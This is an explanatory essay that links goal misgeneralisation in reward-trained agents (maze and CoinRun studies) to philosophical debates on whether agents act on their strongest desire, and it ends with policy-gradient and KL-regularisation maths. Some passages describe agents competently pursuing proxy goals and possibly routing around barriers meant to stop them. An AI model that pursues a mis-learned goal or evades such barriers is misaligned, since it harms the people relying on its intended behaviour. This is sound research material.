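# Whether Reward-Trained Policies Act on Their Strongest Learned Drive or on Context-Integrated Goals

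## The question and how a trained policy produces an action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical signal called reward scores the result, and a training algorithm makes actions that preceded high reward more likely. In one much-studied case, the program steers a cartoon mouse through a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to do this by rewarding them for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the mouse could still navigate new mazes, but it often ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analyzed the internals of one of these networks, which had been trained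 with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. This network steered the mouse to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others.

In every training maze, a mouse that headed for the top right corner ended up at or near the cheese, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned about the same reward. When the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, something other than that reward must determine which way the mouse turns. Training may have left a strong pull towards the corner and a weaker one towards the cheese, with the stronger always winning. Alternatively, the strength of each pull may depend on what is in view. Or the network may work out where each route leads and choose the better result.

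The mouse's behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the mouse would blunder into walls. The term describes what the agent (the mouse together with the network that steers it) does, but not how it arrives at each move.

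### From an image to a move

A policy is the trained function that maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. In the maze, the observation is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and there are five actions: up, right, down, left and staying put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 during training and ended the episode. After training, the network receives only the picture, and its 3.5 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) no longer change. Past reward can therefore affect a move only through how it shaped those parameters.

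The last stage of the network gives each action a raw score, its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step turns the scores into probabilities. The usual step is the softmax function. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ when the agent observes $o$, then

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Taking the exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

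Only the differences between logits affect the action probabilities. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this by adding 1000 to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. A logit of 3 is therefore high or low only relative to the other actions' logits. With two actions, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$, so a lead of 1 gives the leading action a probability of 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

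To turn these probabilities into an action, an agent can either sample, drawing an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable action. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a tension between taking the action with the highest expected payoff and avoiding "starving" the others. Some sampling is useful during training because an action that the agent never tries can never earn reward. After training, the engineer can use either rule, and the choice can make the agent's behaviour look quite different. If the policy gives left a probability of 0.51 and right 0.49, an agent that samples will turn left about half the time, while one that takes the most probable action will turn left every time. An observer of the second agent might infer a settled preference for left, though the policy barely favours it.

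### What the highest logit leaves open

The action with the highest logit is not necessarily the one favored by the agent's strongest drive. An agent that always takes the most probable action takes the one with the highest logit, whether that logit came from a stored reflex, competition between several drives, or a search through hundreds of possible routes. Determining whether a drive was responsible requires examining the computation that produced the logits.

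CoinRun, a second game from Langosco and colleagues, illustrates the gap. The agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The logits therefore favoured running right, but either a tendency to move right or a tendency to seek out the wall could explain that. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached one, which supports the first explanation. Training had also produced a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, and the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin. The agent's moves in ordinary levels could not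 have revealed this, because running right there also leads to the wall.

Researchers can investigate what produced an action by changing the environment in this way or by changing the network itself. Mini and colleagues did the latter by replacing some of the maze network's internal activity with activity recorded in a different maze and checking whether the move changed.

### Three hypotheses

A learned drive is a tendency, strengthened by reward, towards a kind of action or outcome. The word "drive" here does not imply feeling. A context-integrated goal is an outcome that the agent pursues, working out how strongly and by what means from its present situation and its other goals. An agent with a learned drive towards the corner heads for the corner. If the agent instead had the cheese as a context-integrated goal, it would take a different passage when the usual one was blocked, and might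 give up the cheese if the detour set back its other goals too much.

The fixed-ranking hypothesis holds that drives keep the same order of strength across situations, and that the strongest available drive determines the action. A drive is available when whatever it responds to is present. In a softer version, weaker drives sometimes determine the action instead. Brown and Young (2026) used that version in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* for agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Each object gets a single score, and applying the two-action formula above to the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent picks one object over the other. This claim is demanding because 24 scores have to account for choices between all 276 pairs of objects. An agent that mostly chose A over B, B over C and C over A would refute it. The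 hypothesis needs a measure of strength taken from choices other than the one it is supposed to explain. Otherwise "strongest" just means "whichever won", which is an old complaint against claims of this kind.

The hypothesis of situation-weighted drives holds that the situation determines how strongly each drive affects the choice, so drives have no single order of strength. Training fixes the rule that links situations to strengths. Shard theory is the best-known view of this sort. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it first for people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives their central idea that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called shards, which reinforcement has formed. When a friend's smile acts as a reward, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell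 a joke. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* adds that a reinforced shard becomes more likely to trigger again "when given similar cognitive inputs", so a drive can be strong in one situation and have almost no effect in another.

With evaluated plans, by contrast, the agent predicts the results of possible courses of action and chooses between them on that basis. It needs some model of how its surroundings work (that walls stop mice, for instance) and some way of comparing the results. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Pope separated two ingredients that are easy to confuse. The first is a learned tendency to come up with certain plans. Someone working out how to get their mother out of a burning building, for example, thinks of a rescue by the fire crew and not of an explosion that would also technically get her out. The second is a preference that compares plans once there are several. The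 hypothesis requires the agent to compare plans by their predicted results, since an agent that never looks ahead could still have a tendency to come up with good plans.

### Two drives at a fork

A small calculation shows where the hypotheses differ. Suppose the mouse is at a fork, with the corner one way and the cheese the other, and the strength of each drive is the logit of the move that serves it. The corner drive has strength 3 and the cheese drive has strength 2, though a real network need not contain such simple numbers. Softmax gives the move toward the corner a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) \approx 0.73$. A mouse that samples its move goes to the corner about three times in four, and one that takes the most probable move always goes there.

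The cheese is now moved close to the fork, with no further training. If the ranking is fixed, the probability of going to the corner stays at 0.73. If nearness doubles the cheese drive to 4, that drive is now the stronger by 1, so the probability is 0.73 for the cheese and 0.27 for the corner. An agent that evaluates plans could shift in the same way, because a shorter route brings the cheese sooner and training algorithms commonly give later reward less weight. If it also rated the corner plan at 3 and the cheese plan at 4, seeing the mouse turn towards the nearby cheese would rule out the fixed ranking but would not distinguish between the other two hypotheses.

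Now suppose a wall blocks the passage to the cheese, but the cheese stays in place and looks as near as before. If nearness alone sets the cheese drive, it stays at 4, and the mouse still heads for the dead end with probability 0.73. An agent that evaluates plans predicts that the passage no longer leads to cheese. If it rates a plan that achieves nothing at 0, the corner leads by 3, and the agent heads there with probability 0.95.

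| Chance of heading for the corner | Fixed ranking | Situation-weighted drives | Evaluated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese far away | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cheese near | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cheese near, passage blocked | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The blocked passage is the informative row, but it needs careful interpretation. Only an agent that evaluates plans changes course *because* the route fails. An agent with situation-weighted drives might also turn away if walls around an object went along with poor reward in training, because seeing a wall could then weaken its drive toward the object. Mini and colleagues report a similarly ambiguous effect. At equal straight-line distance, their network was much less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer. The network could have been looking ahead along the path, or responding to some visual feature that usually accompanies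 long paths. A cleaner test would use a kind of obstacle that was absent from training and record the agent's first response, before it can learn from failure.

The original mazes do not allow the test because they contain no loops and every open square connects to every other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the task called Cheese in the Corner, in which editing the walls can make the cheese unreachable.

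Each hypothesis predicts that a different kind of change will alter behaviour. Under a fixed ranking of drives, a new situation changes what the agent does only by adding or removing options. With situation-weighted drives, a change in cues can reverse the ranking even if the consequences of every action stay the same, and the agent acts according to how closely the present scene resembles those in which it was rewarded. An agent that evaluates plans responds to changes in the consequences of its actions, to the extent that it predicts them correctly. If a new door to the cheese opens, this agent may go through at once, even though using a door has never led to reward.

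One agent can fit all three descriptions. It might rank outcomes in a fixed order, cheese above corner, and still evaluate plans to find out which it can reach. Situation-weighted drives might determine which plans it compares, which is roughly how Pope's two ingredients would work together. The same agent might also follow cues in familiar mazes and look ahead only in unfamiliar ones. Averages can hide this mixture. Brown and Young let each agent choose between a given pair of objects in 100 mazes and recorded how often it reached each one first. A single score per object could fit those totals well even if distance affected the choice in every maze. An experiment can therefore show what governs a particular choice under particular conditions, but not what kind of agent made it.

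The question matters in practice because it affects how well we can predict an agent's behavior. Brown and Young point out that agents in real use will meet situations outside their training, and that any guarantee of safety depends on knowing in advance what they will do there. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can do more harm than an incompetent one, which causes accidents, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

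The amount of testing needed depends on which hypothesis holds. If the drives have a fixed ranking, testers can measure it in a modest number of situations and apply it to the rest. If the situation sets the weights, thousands of trials without a problem are evidence only about the cues those trials contained, and a drive that never showed up in them may still appear under different cues. If the agent evaluates plans, testers need to know which outcomes it pursues and how well it predicts, because it may reach those outcomes by a route that nobody rewarded, including one around a barrier meant to stop it.

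## What it means for a desire to be strongest

The law of desire is the claim that agents always act on their strongest present motivation to act. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and it is the nearest idea in the philosophy of action to the view that a top-ranked drive decides what an agent does. Thomas Hobbes came close to it in *Leviathan* (1651). He described deliberation as a series of alternating appetites and aversions, and called the last one, which leads directly to the action, the "will". On this view the will is itself an appetite, so it cannot overrule the others from above. But Hobbes identified the will by its position in the series, and the last appetite need not be the strongest.

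Most recent discussion starts from a principle that Donald Davidson formulated and that Randolph Clarke called the "Law of Desire" in 1994. As Sripada reports it in *How is Willpower Possible?* (2012), a person who most desires to do something and believes she is free to do it will do it if she does anything intentionally at all. Someone who most wants to leave a room but stays because she thinks the door is locked is therefore not a counterexample, and neither is someone who faints. Sripada considers Davidson's wording false for several reasons but useful as a starting point.

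In *An Argument for the Law of Desire*, Barnes (2019) argues for the law, which he takes to be essentially the claim that agents always act on their strongest "proximal action motivation". This means their strongest motivation to act now, so wishes and plans for next year do not count. Barnes notes that philosophers had proposed and attacked several forms of the law, but no one had offered an argument for it. He thinks the law would threaten human freedom, because it leaves a person with a given set of motivations little ability to do otherwise.

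The law is weaker than the fixed-ranking hypothesis because it concerns only the motivations an agent has at the time. Someone who most wants company at noon and solitude at midnight can obey it even though her strongest desire changes. So can a maze-running mouse whose pull towards the cheese becomes stronger than its pull towards the corner when the cheese is close. Even if agents always act on their strongest desire, the law doesn't specify what determines the strength of each desire or whether those strengths stay the same across situations.

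### Reid's objection

Defenders of "necessity" held that when motives conflict, the strongest must prevail. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in a 1788 essay, available in a modernised edition as *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (2004), that nobody can accept or reject this claim without some way of telling which motive is stronger.

Two bribes are easy to compare, because the larger sum is the stronger motive. But money and fame differ in kind, as do duty and ambition, and Reid found no rule in his opponents' work for weighing one against the other. If his opponents measure a motive's strength by whether it wins, then "the strongest motive wins" means only that the winning motive wins, which doesn't explain how people choose.

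Reid also considers a better reply, that strength is whatever causes a motive to win, and we infer it from the outcome, as we infer which of two weights is heavier by seeing which side of the scale goes down. He objects that this comparison assumes motives are the only causes of action, which is the point in dispute. A lawyer may win a case without being the better advocate, because the judge decides it. Reid thinks that the person similarly decides between motives, which is close to the later view that an agent takes up an inclination rather than being pushed by it.

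Reid then proposes two measures of a motive's strength. By the "animal test", the stronger of two appetites is the one that is easier to give in to or takes more self-control to resist. By the "rational test", the strongest motive is the one that duty and real happiness most recommend. A hungry person who skips a meal to keep a promise acts on the motive that is weaker by the animal test and stronger by the rational one. Someone who gives in to temptation does the reverse. So neither test always identifies the motive a person acts on, although Reid believed that other animals, which he thought had no self-control, always follow the stronger appetite.

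A defender of the law can accept all this and still ask why the hungry person made the effort. If she made it because she cared more about her promise, then caring more is a kind of strength that Reid's two tests miss. His argument defeats the law on two natural readings of "strongest", so the law's defenders must supply a third.

The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) raises the same dilemma. If we define a desire's strength by its eventual effect on behaviour, we cannot know what someone wants until she acts. The post adds that if small changes in the situation would have altered her decision, her desires seem to have had no settled strengths beforehand.

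### Feeling, value and the tendency to act

The candidates for a better measure follow the main theories of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself some, and if she doesn't she will feel an urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps coming back to it and judges that tea would be a good idea. These theories disagree about which of these effects is essential to desire and which only tend to accompany it. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, examines the corresponding measures of strength and argues that none of them is enough.

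Felt intensity is a good measure of strength for hunger and thirst, but many desires have little feeling attached. Someone who crosses the street to buy groceries wants to cross, but it is unclear whether this desire feels like anything. Felt intensity can also be misleading. Burdman takes from Alfred Mele the case of a psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient but thinks that acting on the attraction would be wrong and might damage her career. The attraction may be what she feels most intensely even if her desire to behave properly is stronger. Burdman's own example is his desire to see his daughter again. It stays in the background while he writes because he is confident that he will see her, but it would feel desperate if he came to doubt that. He thinks the doubt would change his beliefs but not the strength of his desire.

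Burdman makes a similar point about an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998), in which smokers reported stronger cravings when the researchers led them to believe they could soon have a cigarette. He reads this as a change in how pressing the desire felt. The experiment is weaker evidence than the psychiatrist example, since the prospect of a cigarette might strengthen the desire itself, not only the feeling of urgency.

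One could look instead at how a person feels when she gets what she wanted. Joy at a promotion can reveal a desire she had been denying. But a depressed friend may have wanted you to get a promotion and still feel no joy when you do.

Judged value is not a complete account of a desire's strength either. Some theories hold that desiring something is at least partly believing that it is good, so stronger desires might go with firmer beliefs that their objects are good. But infants and animals have desires, and it is doubtful that they judge anything to be good. Burdman also cites Michael Stocker's case of a depressed man who believes he deserves nothing good and strongly wants bad things to happen to him.

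Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory is a version of this idea in which the valuing is implicit. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps to drive learning, and to want it more strongly is to treat it as a greater reward. This handles Stocker's case, since what a person's brain treats as a reward can differ from what he judges to be good. Burdman accepts that a desire can be strong in its power to shape learning, but he doesn't think this is all there is to strength. He also objects that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire.

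The last standard measure of a desire's strength is its tendency to produce action. Burdman draws on Mele, who takes a desire's motivational strength to be roughly its causal power to bring about an attempt to satisfy it. A strong desire can still fail to produce action, for instance when a stronger one prevails. If lightning left a man permanently unable even to try to act, there would still be a fact about which of his desires had been motivationally stronger at that moment.

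This gives the law its best chance of being true, because it supports a short argument. Intentional action needs motivation. If two motivations pull towards incompatible actions, and one has more power to produce an attempt, it will do so unless something else interferes. So the agent acts on the stronger one. The argument is weakest at "unless something else interferes", which is the central issue in the debate about self-control.

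Burdman thinks that even motivational strength misses some aspects of desire. Many people want world peace, and a mathematician may want a proposition to be true, without feeling moved to do anything about it. A student who wants to graduate still wants to while she is asleep, when the desire isn't moving her to act. For lasting desires like hers, he proposes two further measures. One is persistence, or how long the desire lasts and how well it survives discouragement. A professional athlete's wish to compete, for example, may hold up through years of strict diets and pressure. The other is recurrence, or how often the desire comes to mind. Burdman suggests that recurrence explains much of why addiction is difficult, because a person may be able to resist each craving, but the cravings keep coming back.

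Burdman concludes that a desire can be strong in feeling, value, motivation, persistence or recurrence, and perhaps in other ways. None of these measures is privileged, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the question. The measures may well influence one another, which Burdman leaves to empirical research, but a desire can be strong by one measure and weak by another.

If he is right, we can't say which of a smoker's desires is strongest until we specify in what respect. Her desire to smoke might return dozens of times a day and feel urgent each time, yet she might act on her desire to quit every time. The law of desire therefore has to specify one measure in advance. The law is false if strength means felt intensity, as the psychiatrist's case shows, or judged value, as ordinary weakness of will shows. Of the five measures, only motivational strength is tied closely enough to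 action to make the law plausible, but that tie also makes it the most vulnerable to Reid's charge that the law is empty.

### Several desires behind one action

People often have more than one reason for doing something, and a common thesis is that the strengths of the desires behind an action add together. Sripada uses Mele's term "motivational base" for the attitudes that strengthen or weaken a desire. In his example, Jimmy wants to go to veterinary school. Jimmy's wish to be financially secure and his belief that animals ought not to suffer needlessly strengthen this desire. His wish to avoid debt and his fear of an embarrassing rejection weaken it.

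Suppose a woman's desire to stay at home has a strength of 5. Going out would satisfy two other desires, to see a friend and to hear a band, each with a strength of 3. If strengths simply add, going out has a total of 6 and she goes, although her strongest single desire was to stay at home. The thesis can also make the weaker claim that two desires together motivate more than either would alone. If she wants to hear the band mostly because her friend likes it, their combined strength might be only 4, and she would stay at home.

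The law of desire can accommodate this by applying to the total motivation for each available action, which is one reason to state it in terms of motivations to act rather than desires for outcomes. The simpler idea that a single top-ranked desire decides cannot, because even a perfectly stable ranking of the woman's three desires would give the wrong prediction for her evening whenever the two weaker ones together outweighed the strongest. A correct prediction would require both the strengths of the three desires and the rule by which they combine.

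### Resisting what one wants most

Self-control looks like a counterexample to the law. In Sripada's example, Sally is on a diet when the dessert cart arrives, and she wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else. If the law is true, she will eat the pie without even trying to resist. If she instead wants to keep to her diet more, she will keep to it, and it is hard to see why she needs willpower. Yet people seem to resist desires even when those desires are strongest. Philosophers call this synchronic self-control, as opposed to diachronic self-control, in which a person weakens a desire she expects to have later.

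Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith defend the law by denying that synchronic self-control is an action. Their characters Frog and Toad are eating cookies. They care more about health than pleasure, but the sight and smell of the cookies have made their desire to eat stronger for now. Then they happen to think of the cookies as lumps of fat and imagine the fat curdling in their stomachs. The thought weakens the desire, and they stop. The thought comes from habit or temperament rather than a decision, since deciding to have it would require a motivation stronger than the desire to eat. By the time they stop eating, they want to stop more than they want to continue, so the law holds throughout.

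Kennett and Smith claim that all synchronic self-control works this way. Sripada agrees that some of it does but thinks the general claim conflicts with experience, because resisting temptation feels like an effort and not like a lucky thought. He cites brain-imaging studies of people looking at pictures that provoke fear or disgust. The researchers taught participants techniques for reducing their reactions, such as reinterpreting the scene, then cued them just before each picture either to use the technique or simply to look. Greater activity in a network of prefrontal regions predicted less activity in regions involved in emotion, lower ratings of bad feeling and weaker bodily arousal. Since the participants could reduce their reactions on cue, Sripada concludes that they did so intentionally.

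That is good evidence against the claim that people can only wait for helpful thoughts. It provides little evidence for or against the law itself, because the set-up doesn't show that the participants were resisting their strongest desire. They may have wanted to follow the instructions.

Mele's answer to Kennett and Smith relies on a person's ability to intentionally do more than one thing at a time. His example is Ian, who is watching golf on television and thinks he should be painting the shed. Ian wants to watch more than he wants to paint, so he goes on watching. But he can tell himself to get up while he watches. His desire to give himself this order competes with the desire not to give it, which may be weak, and not directly with his desire to watch. So he gives the order, which changes the relative strength of his other desires, and he turns off the television.

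Ian's desire to watch would seem to strengthen his desire to keep quiet, since the order threatens his viewing. Mele agrees that if the desire to watch passed on its full strength, Ian could not give the order, but he thinks attention can prevent this. When the order occurs to Ian, he may be picturing how a freshly painted shed would surprise his wife and giving little thought to the viewing he would miss. Sripada finds this explanation backwards, because we normally think people exert willpower by taking more into account, and Mele's Ian does it by ignoring something.

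Sripada's main objection is that Mele's account leaves no room for a stronger kind of self-control, in which a person never starts to act on his strongest desire. In Sripada's example, Mike has feared dogs since a blond Labrador bit him as a child. He is at his boss's house for dinner when a blond Labrador walks in and starts pawing at his legs. For several minutes his strongest desire is to run, but he judges that this would make a scene, so he forces himself to stay on the sofa and never begins to get up. On Mele's view, an act of self-control always accompanies some action, or the start of one, that serves the stronger desire. Mele would therefore have to redescribe the case so that Mike at least begins to flee before he stops himself.

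To explain how Mike can do it, Sripada divides the mind into two motivational systems. A deliberative system weighs considerations and judges what to do. An emotional system, which includes hunger and cravings as well as fear, produces fast desires that can persist despite that judgement. Only the deliberative system can start an act of willpower, so Mike's desire to run, which belongs to the emotional system, cannot affect whether he uses willpower, however strong it is. Once he does, separate regulatory processes weaken the desire or block it from reaching his muscles. If they are powerful enough, he doesn't act on the desire even though it is the stronger one.

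Sripada argues that this regulatory power is not part of the strength of Mike's desire to stay, so the law can't be defended by counting it and calling that desire his strongest. He compares the case to a man who wants to raise a heavy load and presses a button to make a forklift lift it. The man's desire moves his finger, but the power to lift the load belongs to the forklift. Sripada also imagines that Sally resists the pie on Monday. On Tuesday her desires are exactly as strong, but someone has slipped her a pill that weakens only her regulatory processes, and she gives in. If regulatory power were part of a desire's strength, the pill would have weakened her desire to diet, but by hypothesis that desire was unchanged.

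Clarke had made a similar point with two jets of air blowing at a ping-pong ball from opposite sides of a table. The ball normally moves away from the stronger jet, but if the table slopes steeply enough towards that jet, the ball rolls towards it instead. In Sripada's account, the regulatory processes correspond to the slope. Sripada (2020) keeps this idea in a later account, in which self-control stops states such as emotions and cravings from leading to action.

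These arguments show that a weaker desire could defeat a stronger one. To show that this happens, Sripada uses exposure therapy, a treatment for anxiety in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. He describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the only way up to the office was a glass elevator. During sessions, Paul rates his distress at around 70 to 80 on a scale where 100 is the worst he can imagine. His therapist tells him not to calm himself down, because the treatment works only if he feels the fear. Eventually Paul climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building. Sripada takes Paul's history of avoidance and his distress ratings as evidence that Paul's strongest desire throughout was to get away.

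This is the right kind of evidence, since neither the history nor the ratings depend on whether Paul stayed on the fire escape, but it is not conclusive. The ratings measure feeling, and the psychiatrist's case shows that the most intense feeling need not accompany the strongest motivation. Paul's avoidance took place outside therapy, where fleeing had serious consequences for him but did not mean giving up on a cure. A defender of the law can say that during the sessions his desire to recover had become stronger than his desire to escape.

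Sripada adds that people use willpower only to support their considered judgement against temptation, never the reverse. His account explains this by holding that only the deliberative system can start an act of willpower. On Mele's account, a man who most wanted to keep to his diet could order himself to eat the cake and so overcome his own restraint. Sripada finds this bizarre, but it may be less so than he thinks, since people do sometimes talk themselves into a treat.

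Barnes accepts that the divided mind is a counterexample to the version of the law he argues for, but he holds that a reformulated version survives it and that the case for the law remains serious. Sripada thinks the law applies when desires compete by their own strength alone, but not when one of them brings in regulation. Something like the law also holds within the deliberative system he describes, where the balance of motivations determines whether a person tries to use willpower at all.

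However, a narrower law predicts less. Using it to predict whether Sally will eat the pie requires knowing how much she wants it, whether she will resist, and how effective her resistance will be. Haas (2020), in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, avoids the problem by denying that anyone ever overcomes a desire while it is the strongest. She too divides the mind into several systems, drawing on computational models and neuroscience, but her model rules out such synchronic self-control. So whether the existence of separate systems refutes the law depends on how they interact.

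### Measuring strength before the choice

One comment on *Dimensions of Desire* defends the law of desire by comparing it with physics. If a body fails to accelerate as the known forces on it require, physicists suppose that there is another force, which is how they came to propose dark matter. Likewise, if Sally turns down the pie, we may suppose that she had a stronger desire to refuse it. A reply in the same thread objects that the physical law has enough support to outweigh an isolated measurement against it, while the law of desire does not help anyone make testable predictions.

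The reply seems right, and Reid's scale shows the need for a measure of strength that is independent of the choice. When one side of a scale goes down, we can take off the weights and hang each of them on a spring. If the spring gives the same order, the claim that the heavier weight pulled the scale down has passed a test it could have failed. For Sally, the comparable measures might be how much she would pay for a slice of pie on other evenings and how much she would give up to keep to her diet. A researcher could use these to predict tonight's choice. If the prediction fails and the researcher then declares that the diet must have mattered more tonight, the researcher is inferring the strength of her desires only from the choice they were supposed to explain.

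The strength of a desire may really change from one evening to the next, which makes the test harder. The smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected a cigarette, so a measurement taken with none available could understate how strong the desire will be when someone offers one. To allow for this, a theorist needs a rule, stated beforehand, for how the situation alters the strengths. Where several desires favour the same action, the theorist also needs a rule for combining them. If the theorist works out either rule afterwards to fit what the person did, no behaviour could count against the law.

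The claim that an agent acts on its strongest desire is substantive only if someone can measure how strong each desire is without relying on the choice being explained, and if that measurement could have predicted a different choice.

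## How reward strengthens learned tendencies

To predict choices from the strengths of drives, one needs a rule for how the situation changes those strengths. For a policy trained by reward, part of that rule follows from the mathematics of training.

### One reward, two actions

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward. Suppose a policy has just two actions, and let their logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, be its only parameters. If the actions have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and earn rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the average reward is $J = \pi_1 r_1 + \pi_2 r_2$. Under softmax, a small rise in $z_1$ raises $\pi_1$ at the rate $\pi_1\pi_2$ and lowers $\pi_2$ at the same rate, so

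$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_1} = \pi_1 \pi_2 (r_1 - r_2)$$

The training algorithm cannot use this formula directly, because the agent takes one action at a time and sees only the reward for that one. It works from single tries instead. When the agent takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$, each logit $z_b$ changes by

$$\Delta z_b = \alpha\, r\, (\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi_b)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the other. To check this, note that the agent tries action 1 with probability $\pi_1$, which changes $z_1$ by $\alpha r_1 \pi_2$, and tries action 2 with probability $\pi_2$, which changes $z_1$ by $-\alpha r_2 \pi_1$. The average change is $\alpha\pi_1\pi_2(r_1 - r_2)$, which is the learning rate times the gradient.

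An agent with two actions and equal logits chooses each action with a probability of 0.50. Suppose it takes action 1 and earns a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 1. The logit for action 1 rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, which gives action 1 a lead of 1 and a probability of 0.73. A second reward for the same action adds only 0.54 to the lead and raises the probability to 0.82. The updates keep shrinking as the action's probability approaches 1.

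A single reward has a much larger effect on a rare action than on a common one. If action 1 starts with a probability of 0.10, one reward raises it to 0.40. But the agent tries the action only one time in ten, so it seldom has the chance to earn that reward.

Many algorithms also subtract the expected reward, often estimated by a critic. If the estimate is 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as only 0.2, and the action's probability rises to 0.55 from equal logits. A reward of 0.5 counts as −0.3, so the action becomes less likely even though it was rewarded. The strength of a tendency therefore doesn't simply reflect the total reward it has received.

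### Carrying a reward into new situations

A policy with only two adjustable logits would act the same way everywhere. Real policies compute their logits from features of the situation. In the simplest case, each feature $x_i$ has a weight $w_{b,i}$ for each action, and the logit is the weighted sum $z_b(x) = \sum_i w_{b,i}\, x_i$. The policy gradient now changes the weights, each in proportion to the value of its feature when the agent acted. In another situation $x'$, the logits therefore change by

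$$\Delta z_b(x') = \alpha\, r\, (\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi_b) \sum_i x_i x'_i$$

The final sum measures how far the features of the two situations overlap.

Suppose a mouse that can go left or right earns a reward of 1 for going right. The situation has four features: cheese on the right, the maze's corner on the right, a wall above and a dead end behind. Each feature has the value 0.5, so the situation's overlap with itself is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the mouse meets the same situation again, it goes right with probability 0.73, as before. A new situation that shares two of the four features has an overlap of 0.5, so going right has a lead of 0.5 over going left and a probability of 0.62. In a situation with none of these features, the probability of going right stays at 0.50.

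The calculation does not depend on whether a feature had anything to do with the reward. If the new situation has the wall and the dead end but no cheese, the mouse still goes right with probability 0.62. Further training can correct this if the mouse also meets walls and dead ends where going right earns little reward. The original mazes offered little such correction for the cheese and the corner.

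Two cues with the same history of reward can end up with different influence. If the network represents the corner with a value of 1 and the cheese with 0.5, each reward adds twice as much to the corner's weight. That weight then multiplies a value twice as large, so the corner contributes four times as much to the logit.

Deep networks learn their features as well as the weights on them, so the overlap between two situations changes during training. For one small training step, the same calculation holds if the neural tangent kernel replaces the simple sum. This kernel measures how much a parameter change made in one situation alters the outputs in another. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests that networks more easily learn behavior that builds on what they have already learned. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a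 bear might learn to run from large furry animals in general.

Rewarding an action strengthens it most in situations like the rewarded one. This is a natural way for drives whose strength depends on the situation to arise, but it does not show that trained policies have such drives. If the features that matter most are present in every situation, the policy will behave as though its drives had a fixed ranking. A feature could also be the result of a prediction, such as "this passage leads to cheese", in which case the same update would strengthen acting on predictions.

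### When training starts from existing habits

The examples so far began with an indifferent policy. A language model usually begins reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict large amounts of text, so it already has strong habits. Engineers often want to keep most of them. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and training aims to maximise

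$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they differ more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$ as setting how strongly movement away from the starting policy is penalized.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, a result it credits to Rafailov and colleagues. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. That requires $r(a) - \beta \log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ to have the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

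$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting policy takes a habitual action with probability 0.90 and an alternative with probability 0.10. The reward is 0 for the habitual action and 1 for the alternative.

| $\beta$ | Multiplier for the alternative, $e^{1/\beta}$ | New probability of the alternative |
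|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 |

The habitual action starts with a lead of 2.2 logits, and the reward adds $1/\beta$ to the logit of the alternative. The two effects balance at a $\beta$ of about 0.46. Above that value, the policy still favours the habitual action after training is complete, even though that action earns nothing. Predicting which action will prevail therefore requires knowing $\beta$ as well as the old habit and the reward.

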